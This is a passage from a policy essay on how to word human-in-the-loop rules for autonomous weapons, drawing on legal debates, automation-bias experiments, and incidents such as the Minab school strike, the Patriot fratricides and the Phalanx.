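The proposals also differ on what should happen when a mission goes wrong. The ICRC wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, as far as feasible, and accepts self-destruction where that is not possible. The December draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a state could choose the mechanism alone. A timer can end a search after an hour, but it cannot detect that a bus has stopped beside the target radar.

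ARI proposes a different kind of time limit. In an April 2026 paper, it asks Congress to guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. ARI argues that an operator with less time rubber-stamps what the machine proposes. Five seconds may be enough to notice an obvious mistake but is probably too short to check a target. The effect of the guarantee also depends on when the engagement begins. If it begins at launch, a Harpy crew could meet the requirement by pausing for five seconds before launch, and the weapon could attack two hours later with nobody watching.

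### Whether the law already requires human judgment

Lawyers disagree about whether the law of war requires human judgment at all. A drafter therefore cannot rely on it to require that a person judge each attack as it happens, and has to choose which moment counts as initiating force.

The ICRC holds that international humanitarian law requires people to make the judgments behind an attack. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and states and armed groups can act only through people. The ICRC adds that these judgments depend on context and cannot be reduced to numbers in a target profile. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands might look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder a rifle and fire.

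Jensen, an American law professor, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, and that a machine may in future do it as well as a person or better. He cites Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the law focuses on humans merely because of its history. Jensen also writes that the parties to the CCW had not acknowledged that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly conclude that the law forbids some conceivable autonomous weapons and many possible uses, but not autonomy as such.

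The text of Article 57 supports the ICRC's view of who bears the duty, since "those who plan or decide" are people. This does not mean they must do every part of the analysis themselves, and Sari thinks they may delegate some of the verification. Jensen's argument is also largely about machines that do not exist yet. His point about state opinion is weaker since September 2026, when the Geneva experts agreed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But states did not agree on when people must exercise them. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

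The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as a separate attack, but dates all of them from the weapon's activation, because people can make legal judgments only before it starts acting alone. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, since it prevents commanders from blaming the weapon for the targets it found. Using the same dating in a human-in-the-loop rule would be a mistake, because a person would then have initiated every strike by definition.

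According to Cook's summary, Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that fighters without uniforms can be told from civilians only by their intentions, which a machine cannot read. If that is right, a human has to judge the person shortly before the weapon fires. The argument is strong for attacks on people in a town, but weak for a Harpy that attacks military radars in a desert.

Existing law comes closest to requiring a late human decision in its rules on precautions. The ICRC holds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse attackers from taking feasible precautions. If they could feasibly use another weapon that would let an operator stop the strike and spare civilians, the law may require them to use it. A unit with both Harpies and radio-controlled drones in range might therefore have to send a drone, while a unit that has only Harpies, or faces heavy jamming, might not.

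## Requiring a human for selection, for initiation, or for both

A person can choose the target of an attack and leave the moment of the strike to a machine, or give the order to fire on a target that a machine has chosen. A rule that requires "a human" without naming the step lets an armed force decide which step the person performs. Here, "select" means deciding which particular object to attack, and "initiate" means committing the weapon to a strike on it. A person or a machine can perform each step, which makes four arrangements, and the table gives a weapon for each. The word "offensive" is left aside for now.

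| Who selects | Who initiates | Weapon | Covered by "select and initiate" | Covered by "select or initiate" | Covered by "select" alone | Covered by "initiate" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | AMRAAM that a pilot locks onto an aircraft and fires | No | No | No | No |
| Human | Machine | Drone that follows a lorry an operator has marked and strikes once no other vehicle is near | No | Yes | No | Yes |
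| Machine | Human | C-RAM gun, when an operator must authorise fire | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Machine | Machine | Harpy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

C-RAM is the US Army's gun system for shooting down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its computer finds and tracks them. A former operator quoted by DiNapoli described the human part as pressing a button that authorises the weapon to destroy them. The lorry drone is hypothetical.

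Every clause covers the Harpy and none covers the AMRAAM, so the wording matters only for the two mixed arrangements, in which a person handles one step and the machine handles the other. "Select and initiate" leaves both of them out. An army can therefore take a weapon out of that class by putting a person at only one of the two steps, and the easiest way is usually to have someone press a button before the weapon fires.

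### "Or" in the scope and "or" in the duty

Using "or" in a scope clause makes a rule cover more weapons, but using it in the duty makes the rule easier to satisfy. If a human must select the target or initiate the force, the AMRAAM, the lorry drone and the C-RAM gun all comply, and only the Harpy does not. If the human must do both, only the AMRAAM complies.

The reversal is a matter of logic. Forbidding a machine to do two things together is the same as requiring a human to do at least one of them, and forbidding it to do either is the same as requiring a human to do both:

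- "No machine may select and initiate" means "a human must select or initiate".
- "No machine may select or initiate" means "a human must select and initiate".

A drafter who turns a prohibition into a requirement therefore has to change "or" to "and". Suppose a campaigner proposes that no system may select targets or initiate lethal force, and a legislator who prefers positive language changes this to "a human must select targets or initiate lethal force". The campaigner's rule forbids three of the four arrangements, while the legislator's forbids only the one in which the system does both.

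The common wording has a less obvious version of the same problem. Its scope uses the wide "or", but it only requires a person to take some positive decision before the weapon attacks. Marking the lorry and pressing the C-RAM button are both such decisions, so the rule covers both weapons but both already comply. On the loosest reading, even launching a Harpy would comply. The wide "or" therefore changes very little unless the rule also has clauses on time, information or records that the two mixed arrangements must follow.

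A better draft would base the duty on what the machine does. A person would have to approve each target the system selects and the start of each attack it would otherwise start itself. Under this draft, the lorry drone would need its operator's approval to attack once the road was clear. One act can meet both requirements if the operator examines the target and then presses the button. But if the operator only sees a light come on, pressing the button approves the firing and leaves the selection to the machine.

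### The case for each requirement

A rule about initiation alone is the easiest to enforce, because a named person presses a button at a particular time and place, and software can log it. Horowitz and Scharre write in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that, in practice, human control would mean being able to identify the person who decided to use lethal force. The person who gives the final order is also best placed to notice that something has changed. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, quote the Estonian and Finnish delegations in Geneva, who placed the crucial point at "the final interaction" between a human and a weapon before it delivers force.

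The argument for requiring a human at selection is that this is when someone tells civilians from fighters. Military Times reported that members of Congress heard an example at a hearing in September 2026. In Kirkuk in 2004, a patrol led by army squad leader Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were a bridegroom's brothers, shooting in celebration. They would have matched a target profile for armed men firing from a vehicle, and a soldier who only confirmed the match would have killed them. At that range, selecting and initiating were practically one decision, so the story supports requiring a human for both nearly as well. A selection rule also works better under jamming, because an operator can choose a vehicle while the radio link still works and let the machine decide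 when to strike.

Requiring a person for both steps makes up for the weakness of each, because a choice of target can go out of date before the weapon fires, and a person who only gives the order to fire may not know what the target is. It also slows the decision. DiNapoli recounts that in February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the command that defends North American airspace, told senators that the United States had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance". The C-RAM operator likewise said that pressing the button came close to the limit of what people can react to.

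Requiring a human for both steps also becomes unworkable when an enemy jams communications, but for fewer weapons than critics suggest. An operator who locks a Switchblade onto a vehicle and orders the attack has completed both steps before losing the link. The problem arises with weapons that must find a target, or wait for the right time to attack, after losing contact. Supporters of the requirement should acknowledge that it effectively bans the use of those weapons in jammed areas.

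If a drafter could have only one of the two, selection would protect civilians better and initiation would be easier to police.

### Software that recommends targets

Suppose software like Habsora lists a hundred buildings, an officer approves each one, and crews launch the missiles. A person initiated every attack, so this would satisfy a rule that requires a human only for initiation, whether the officer studied each building for an hour or approved the list unread.

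A rule about selection works only slightly better, because it doesn't cover software that leaves the final choice to an officer. To cover that software, the scope clause would need additional wording, such as "or recommend a particular person or object for attack". This would include a program that nominates targets but not Project Maven's labeling of drone images. The rule could then specify what the officer's approval must involve.

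Reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targeting recommendations in Gaza, drew public attention to nominal human approval. According to early reports, officers had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider this probably incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Both accounts come from journalism, and neither is conclusive. If the later one is right, giving each officer more time would not have solved the problem, because a commander who accepts a low confidence level has already accepted more wrong names on the list, and an officer who carefully follows that instruction will approve many of them.

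#### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 21 September, but the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports the findings as described by anonymous officials who took part. They blamed an accumulation of smaller failures: outdated intelligence, hurried planning, cuts in the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

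The original mistake was in a database that people maintained. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, an analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but the notes went into a separate system, and the main targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

AI seems to have mattered because people expected it to catch such mistakes. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to investigators, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *Did AI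 and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites people familiar with the review, who said that preparing target lists took staff hours in earlier conflicts and that Maven cut much of that work to minutes. No one from the teams that assess civilian harm reviewed the site.

These accounts do not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target. They describe a process in which people were formally responsible for choosing the target and launching the missiles, since a Tomahawk of this kind flies to a location its users have set. The strike therefore seems to belong in the same row of the table as the AMRAAM. It would have complied with a rule requiring a human for selection, for initiation or for both, unless the rule also specified what a person must do before an approval counts.

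### Experiments on deference to machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Experiments have found both, and the size of each depends heavily on the task.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times. In ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received randomly right or wrong advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer.

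They changed it in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. Still, the pattern suggests that knowing a little about AI makes people more willing to follow its advice and that knowing more makes them less willing.

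In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They analysed the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all the trials analysed, including those with correct advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 percent of trials.

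Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking each image as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

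When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 percent in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. A humanlike robot had slightly more influence than a plain machine that answered in a text box, but people still changed their minds in 65.1 percent of cases with the text box.

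These results most likely differ because Holbrook's participants could not check the robot's answer. The symbol had vanished, and nobody told them whether their earlier choices had been right. The West Point cadets still had the aircraft's shape and a guide to compare it with. An officer who sees only a recommendation and a grid reference is closer to Holbrook's participants, and one who sees recent images and the reasons for the recommendation is closer to the cadets. Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that future work should test people with relevant expertise.

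Two other recent studies found no special deference to machines. In an experiment described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), people were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, particularly when many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, then asked them to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war. About half moved towards the adviser's recommendation (48.8 percent with the robot and 47.6 percent with the human). When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 who had moved changed their answer again. On this small sample, the risk seems to be deference to any trusted adviser,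 including an officer's human staff.

None of these experiments tested a trained targeting officer under fire, working through a long list of targets with a system that is almost always right. Automation bias may well be worse in that situation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Their own study also could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The reliance on Maven before Minab looks like an error of that kind.

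### Mistakes that people make without machines

Defenders of automated targeting reply, with plenty of evidence, that people also kill the wrong people. According to Kahn's paper, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. American drone strikes directed by people have killed hundreds of civilians by official counts and low thousands by independent ones, and Holbrook's team attribute most of these deaths at least partly to human cognitive biases. A human failure also kept the Minab school on a list of military sites.

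The reply rebuts one argument for a human in the loop, that a person's approval always makes an attack more accurate. Sometimes it does not, and when the machine is better than the operator, each override may make the result worse. The reply does not answer Vance's reason, which is that decisions over life and death belong to people whatever their error rate. It also leaves open how often machines err in the field. At the September hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked to what extent the Pentagon was even checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

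Machines have also made errors. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine errors, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

A rule can take account of both kinds of error by treating a warning not to attack differently from a recommendation to attack. Software that warns that an aircraft is a civilian airliner neither selects a target nor initiates force, so a human-in-the-loop rule need not restrict it. An armed force that requires a person to approve every attack could also let such a warning stop an attack until a second officer had reviewed it. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that search for facts that would disqualify a target.

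### What an approval must include

A standard example of nominal human control is a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. If a weapon fires at each press, a human has fired it, but that person knows nothing about the target and has decided nothing. DiNapoli uses a version of this example to show that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum standard for the human's involvement, because it applies equally to an officer who understands the attack and to one who isn't paying attention.

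Advocates of "meaningful human control" have tried to define that threshold. Article 36, a British campaign group that brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, asked for adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the result. A year later the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, proposed a stricter standard that would require the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly.

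Horowitz and Scharre objected that commanders have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a stone once it is thrown. They argued that a definition most weapons in history would fail does little to identify what is new in autonomy. They asked instead for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and weapons and training that make control effective. They are right about the abort requirement and the word "full", but their objection does not weaken the demand for information, which appears on all three lists.

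For a human-in-the-loop rule, three conditions seem to matter most.

The officer needs evidence about the object as well as the machine's output: what the object is, why the software nominated it, who is nearby, and how old the data are. The age of the imagery would have been the crucial fact at Minab. Some AI systems make such evidence hard to provide. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and military ethicist, told the September hearing that small changes in input can substantially change the outputs of statistical systems, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. Holbrook's team suggest testing whether it helps to make people deliberate before they see the machine's output. An officer who has already written down what a building appears to be can at least notice when the output differs.

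A minimum time for each decision does not help much if an officer has to make hundreds in a row. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. One officer approving them at that pace would have had about 86 seconds per target, and ten officers working without a break would have had about 14 minutes per target. Much of the approval presumably came earlier, but a rule about time also has to limit how many targets one person approves. Commanders have an incentive to raise that number. The US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

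An officer must be able to refuse a strike without having to justify the refusal to a superior who is counting strikes, and the weapon must not fire if the officer does not respond. C-RAM is a doubtful case because the operator has only a short time before the gun fires automatically. If the gun fires when that time runs out, the operator has only a veto and is on the loop rather than in it. Refusal must also be a real possibility in practice. If a log shows that an officer never refused a recommendation, the software may be excellent or the officer may have stopped checking. Inspectors could tell which by inserting a few deliberately wrong recommendations during exercises.

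Even an officer who meets all three conditions can judge only what appears on the screen. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander gives too much weight to one of several visible options, from software filtering that keeps some options from appearing. The filtering matters legally because Article 57 requires attackers who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to take the one that endangers civilians least. An officer shown a single target to approve or reject cannot make that comparison. The officer can still refuse an unlawful target, but may approve a lawful one without learning that a safer one existed.

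Accountability, which Article 36 also listed, needs care too. In 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering had made the crew's mistakes more likely, but no one responsible for developing or deploying the system is known to have faced consequences. DiNapoli takes this as a warning about focusing on whoever is in the loop. If a rule makes the approving officer answerable for every strike but does not cover the people who built the software and set its thresholds, the officer's signature mainly protects those people. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

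### One standard or several

The time and information a person has to approve an attack vary from one weapon to another. A pilot in an air battle may have seconds to decide and only sensor data to rely on, while a planner attacking a fixed site may have weeks. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that no single standard can suit all weapons. A loose standard, such as the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise control when they plan an attack, lets a weapon act without restraint among civilians after launch. A strict standard would forbid defences such as Iron Dome, whose automatic fire at rockets raises few of the same worries.

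They arrange human control in five levels:

1. A human selects the target and initiates the attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks while a human supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. Any level with less human control needs an exception, which depends on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. Level 3 could suffice for targets that people chose during planning, or for attacks in places where a human has confirmed that there are no civilians. Level 4 could suffice for guns that defend a ship or a base. Level 5 would never be acceptable. Loitering, learned behaviour and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so they count as reasons for more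 human control.

The scheme classifies decision-support software more precisely than the four-cell table does. Software that offers an officer several targets to compare belongs at level 2 and is acceptable by default. The same software belongs at level 3 and needs an exception if it offers only one target to approve or reject. An official could check this useful distinction by looking at the screen, but would not see which options the software left out.

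Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on the exceptions internationally, so that no army can exempt its own weapons. But the parties to the CCW could not agree in November even on whether their eventual rules will be binding, and a list of exceptions with conditions on mission and terrain would be much harder to negotiate. Within one country, a legislature could write the list. If it left the task to the defence ministry, the ministry would probably exempt most of its weapons.

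A single standard would let everyone see when an army breaks it, and its supporters can reasonably fear that a long list of exceptions would undermine the rule. On the evidence, however, a single standard would have to be either so loose that an operator could meet it by pressing a button whenever a light came on, or so strict that navies would ignore it. A workable compromise would apply the same three conditions to every human approval and vary only which weapons need approval. Limiting the rule to offensive systems already attempts something similar for defensive weapons, but the word "offensive" sets no conditions on where a weapon is placed or what it fires at.

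## What the words "offensive" and "lethal" leave out

The word "offensive" excludes from the rule most of the weapons that already attack without a person's approval. Defensive systems, including mines, are the most common autonomous weapons, according to TRENDS Research's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025). Drafters exempt defensive systems because an incoming missile leaves people only seconds to react, and because the targets are mostly objects. According to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, some forces already use fully autonomous anti-missile systems on warships, but nobody is known to have used them against people.

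A shortage of time and the absence of people justify different exemptions. A shortage of time could also excuse a sentry gun that fires at a man running towards a fence. The absence of people could also excuse a Harpy sent to destroy an unattended radar deep inside another country. A drafter who writes only "offensive" has not specified which reason justifies the exemption.

### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun that navies mount on ships as a last defence against missiles. One of its two radars searches the sky, and the other tracks the approaching object and the bullets so that the computer can correct the gun's aim until they meet. Before firing, the computer checks whether the object is closing on the ship, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether it could still turn and hit the ship. It does not check for the coded signal that friendly aircraft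 use to identify themselves. Sailors set the limits beforehand and choose whether the gun needs their command to fire.

Navies want the automatic mode because a ship has little time to stop a low-flying missile. The curve of the earth hides the missile from the ship's radar until it is close. The range in kilometres at which the radar can first see it is about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the missile's heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water therefore first sees a missile flying at 5 metres when it is roughly 27 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in 90 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres a second covers it in 30. The ship's longer-range defences use most of this time. The Phalanx reaches only about 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile crosses in five seconds and the faster one in less than two.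 Five seconds is also the minimum that ARI would guarantee an operator before other lethal engagements, so a sailor who took that long to approve the shot would be too late to stop either missile. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx in the Red Sea against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

People still decide when to put the gun in automatic mode. A rule could require a ship's officer to decide when to use that mode and for how long, without requiring anyone to approve each burst. A blanket exemption for defensive systems would rule out that requirement too.

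The gun has also hit people. During an American exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso destroyed a target drone, kept firing as the wreck fell, and struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. In 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target, but both crew members ejected safely. A newer version has an infrared camera that lets a sailor aim the gun at small boats, so the same gun can fire at a missile or at a boat with a crew, depending on its mode.

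### The exemptions in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive describes its exemptions much more closely than the single word "offensive" does. In the 2023 text, four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review that other autonomous weapons do:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are designed to work as autonomous ones;
2. operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage "materiel targets" for local defence, to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", either in static defence of crewed installations or on board the crewed platforms they protect;
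3. operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
4. autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, to materiel targets.

A saturation attack sends more missiles than the defenders can deal with one at a time. All four kinds remain subject to the directive's rules on testing and training and to its standard of human judgment.

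The second exemption fits the Phalanx almost exactly. It requires the weapon to be operator-supervised, so somebody must be able to stop it. The limit to "materiel targets", which replaced a 2012 condition that barred selecting humans as targets, excludes an SGR-1 sentry gun in automatic mode. The words "local" and "intercept" exclude a missile fired at the enemy's launchers a hundred kilometres away, which a commander could otherwise call defence. But a crewed aircraft or boat still seems to count as materiel, so the exemption covers weapons that may kill the people on board.

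The third exemption, which the Pentagon added in 2023, is looser because it does not repeat the condition about intercepting an attack. Suppose an air force sends an uncrewed aircraft 200 kilometres into enemy territory to bomb a bridge and lets it protect itself on the way. Shooting down a missile fired at the aircraft is plainly defence. Destroying the radar that tracks the aircraft also protects it, and a radar is materiel, so the wording could also cover that attack if an operator supervises it. Yet the attack is nearly the same as a Harpy's, and it supports a plainly offensive mission.

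### Whether a weapon can be offensive

Diplomats tried to separate offensive weapons from others long before anyone built an autonomous weapon. In February 1932, delegates from about sixty states met in Geneva for a disarmament conference under the League of Nations. In April they accepted the principle of abolishing certain kinds of weapons for all countries, and they asked committees of experts to identify the weapons that were "most specifically offensive", most effective against national defences, or most threatening to civilians.

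The experts could not agree on a list. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate, is remembered for remarking that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at. Britain and the United States, which had the largest battle fleets, considered submarines offensive but not battleships. States with smaller navies saw submarines as the coastal defence they could afford. Germany argued that the Treaty of Versailles already showed what counted as offensive, since it had forbidden Germany tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference wound down the following year.

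The American political scientist Robert Jervis quotes the remark in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), but he thought the distinction could still be drawn in some cases. A fortification that cannot move, for example, threatens a neighbour less than a tank does. He also used air defence to warn against simple labels. Egypt could not have attacked across the Suez Canal in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft weapons seem obviously defensive because they must wait for the enemy to come to them. An automatic interceptor could cover an advance in the same way today.

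Later scholars have mostly asked whether the technology of a period favours attackers or defenders. Jack Levy (1984), in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology*, concluded that this idea was too vague to be useful in theory. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998) defended it in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?*, measuring the balance by comparing what an attacker must spend to take territory with what a defender must spend to hold it. Their measure depends on geography and the size of the forces as well as on technology. It may describe the balance between two states quite well, but it cannot be used to classify an individual weapon as offensive or defensive.

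A single shot can also be both defensive and offensive. An invading column may bring a truck-mounted gun that automatically shoots down drones. The gun defends the column, but the column is advancing, and the invading government will probably say it went to war in self-defence. The phrase "offensive systems" does not specify whether an official should judge the shot, the advance or the war. The law of war avoids this question because the First Additional Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", as the campaign group Article 36 points out in a 2019 policy note. Defenders therefore have the same duty to check their targets as invaders.

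The word "offensive" also gives poor results for the test weapons. The SGR-1 stands on South Korea's side of the border and waits for someone to approach, which is about as defensive as a weapon can be, but in automatic mode it would shoot people whom nobody had chosen. Anyone who shares Vance's reason for the rule should want it among the first weapons covered. The Harpy could count as offensive or defensive, since a country under invasion might launch it against the invader's radars and call that defence, so a maker could hardly tell in advance whether the rule covered its product.

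### The Patriot accidents of 2003

In 2003 American Patriot batteries went to Kuwait and Iraq to protect troops and bases from missiles. On 23 March one battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet, which was returning to base in Kuwait, as a radar-homing missile. The battery received no friend-or-foe signal from the aircraft, and its crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died. The next day a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile.

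On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how the battery's displays showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired. Nobody had ordered it to fire, whereas a person had approved the shot at the Tornado.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the system was built to meet. But in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, and for every missile engaged, friendly aircraft flew thousands of sorties.

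A rule that exempted defensive systems would not have applied to these batteries, although the aircraft they hit had people in them. Applying the rule to them might have saved the F/A-18's pilot, but it would not have saved the Tornado's crew unless the rule also specified what the person approving the shot had to know. Exempting systems that fire only at missiles is also risky, because the crews believed they were firing at missiles and would have thought they were obeying that limit. Such an exemption therefore needs conditions, such as keeping friendly aircraft on routes away from the battery and using automatic mode only when crews expect a heavy attack.

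### Limits by place and by target

Several limits are more concrete than "offensive" and could replace it. The table shows which weapons each limit would exempt from the requirement that a person approve attacks. It assumes that the gun travelling with the invading column fires only at drones attacking the column, and that the drone at the petrol station recognised only objects.

| Weapons exempt from human approval | Phalanx firing at a missile | Anti-drone gun with an invading column | SGR-1 in automatic mode | Harpy over enemy territory | Drone at the petrol station |
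|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive systems | Exempt | Disputed | Exempt | Disputed | Not exempt |
| Weapons at a fixed site | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Weapons that fire only at incoming munitions | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Weapons that attack only objects | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Weapons that attack only objects that are military by nature | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |

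Whether a weapon is at a fixed site is the easiest condition to check. Jervis quotes military experts from an interwar disarmament conference who thought that arms unable to move under their own power could only defend a state's territory. But exempting weapons at fixed sites would work badly for this rule, because the exemption would leave out every ship and cover the SGR-1. It would also cover weapons at a base that an army has built on occupied land.

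Limiting the exemption to incoming munitions fits both of the original reasons for it, since these targets leave little time to respond and have nobody aboard. The limit resembles Czechia's request in Geneva on 31 August to exempt systems that respond to "incoming material threats" under strict time constraints. It also means that each shot is judged on its own, so nobody has to decide who the aggressor is. The anti-drone gun is exempt whether its column is invading or defending, which seems right for a rule about decisions over human lives.

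The limit would require a person to approve fire at crewed aircraft, even when they are attacking. A ship's crew often has time for that. By the same formula, a jet at 3,000 metres comes over the ship's radar horizon about 240 kilometres away, and at 250 metres a second it takes about 16 minutes to arrive. A helicopter that appears from behind a headland leaves far less time, and a navy would raise that case. The drafter would also have to define "munition" to include one-way attack drones, and decide whether to add reconnaissance drones, which have no crew aboard but are not about to hit anything.

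#### Objects and people

An exemption for weapons that attack only objects would be much wider. The UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross drew a similar line in August 2026, when they called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans, as opposed to missiles or infrastructure. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots* (2026) said the strike in Zaporizhzhia had already crossed that line. But if that drone was looking for propane tanks, it was targeting an object, even though it had three victims. The newspaper's other example is a Ukrainian test two years earlier that killed Russian soldiers, according to an official quoted in New Scientist. It may be a better example, depending on what those drones were looking for.

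The ICRC has put the distinction into treaty language. Its proposed ban covers autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence and any others "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of illegal attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that police might use these weapons.

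Article 36 gives reasons that do not depend on how often the weapon makes mistakes. A sensor can detect a rifle, but whether the person holding it may lawfully be attacked depends on context and on contested legal concepts, such as taking a direct part in hostilities. If armies responded by clearing people from the area where the weapon operates, the group fears that anyone found there would have to prove they were not a target, which reverses the law's presumption that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. It also objects that a weapon matching people with stored profiles treats them as data rather than as fellow human beings.

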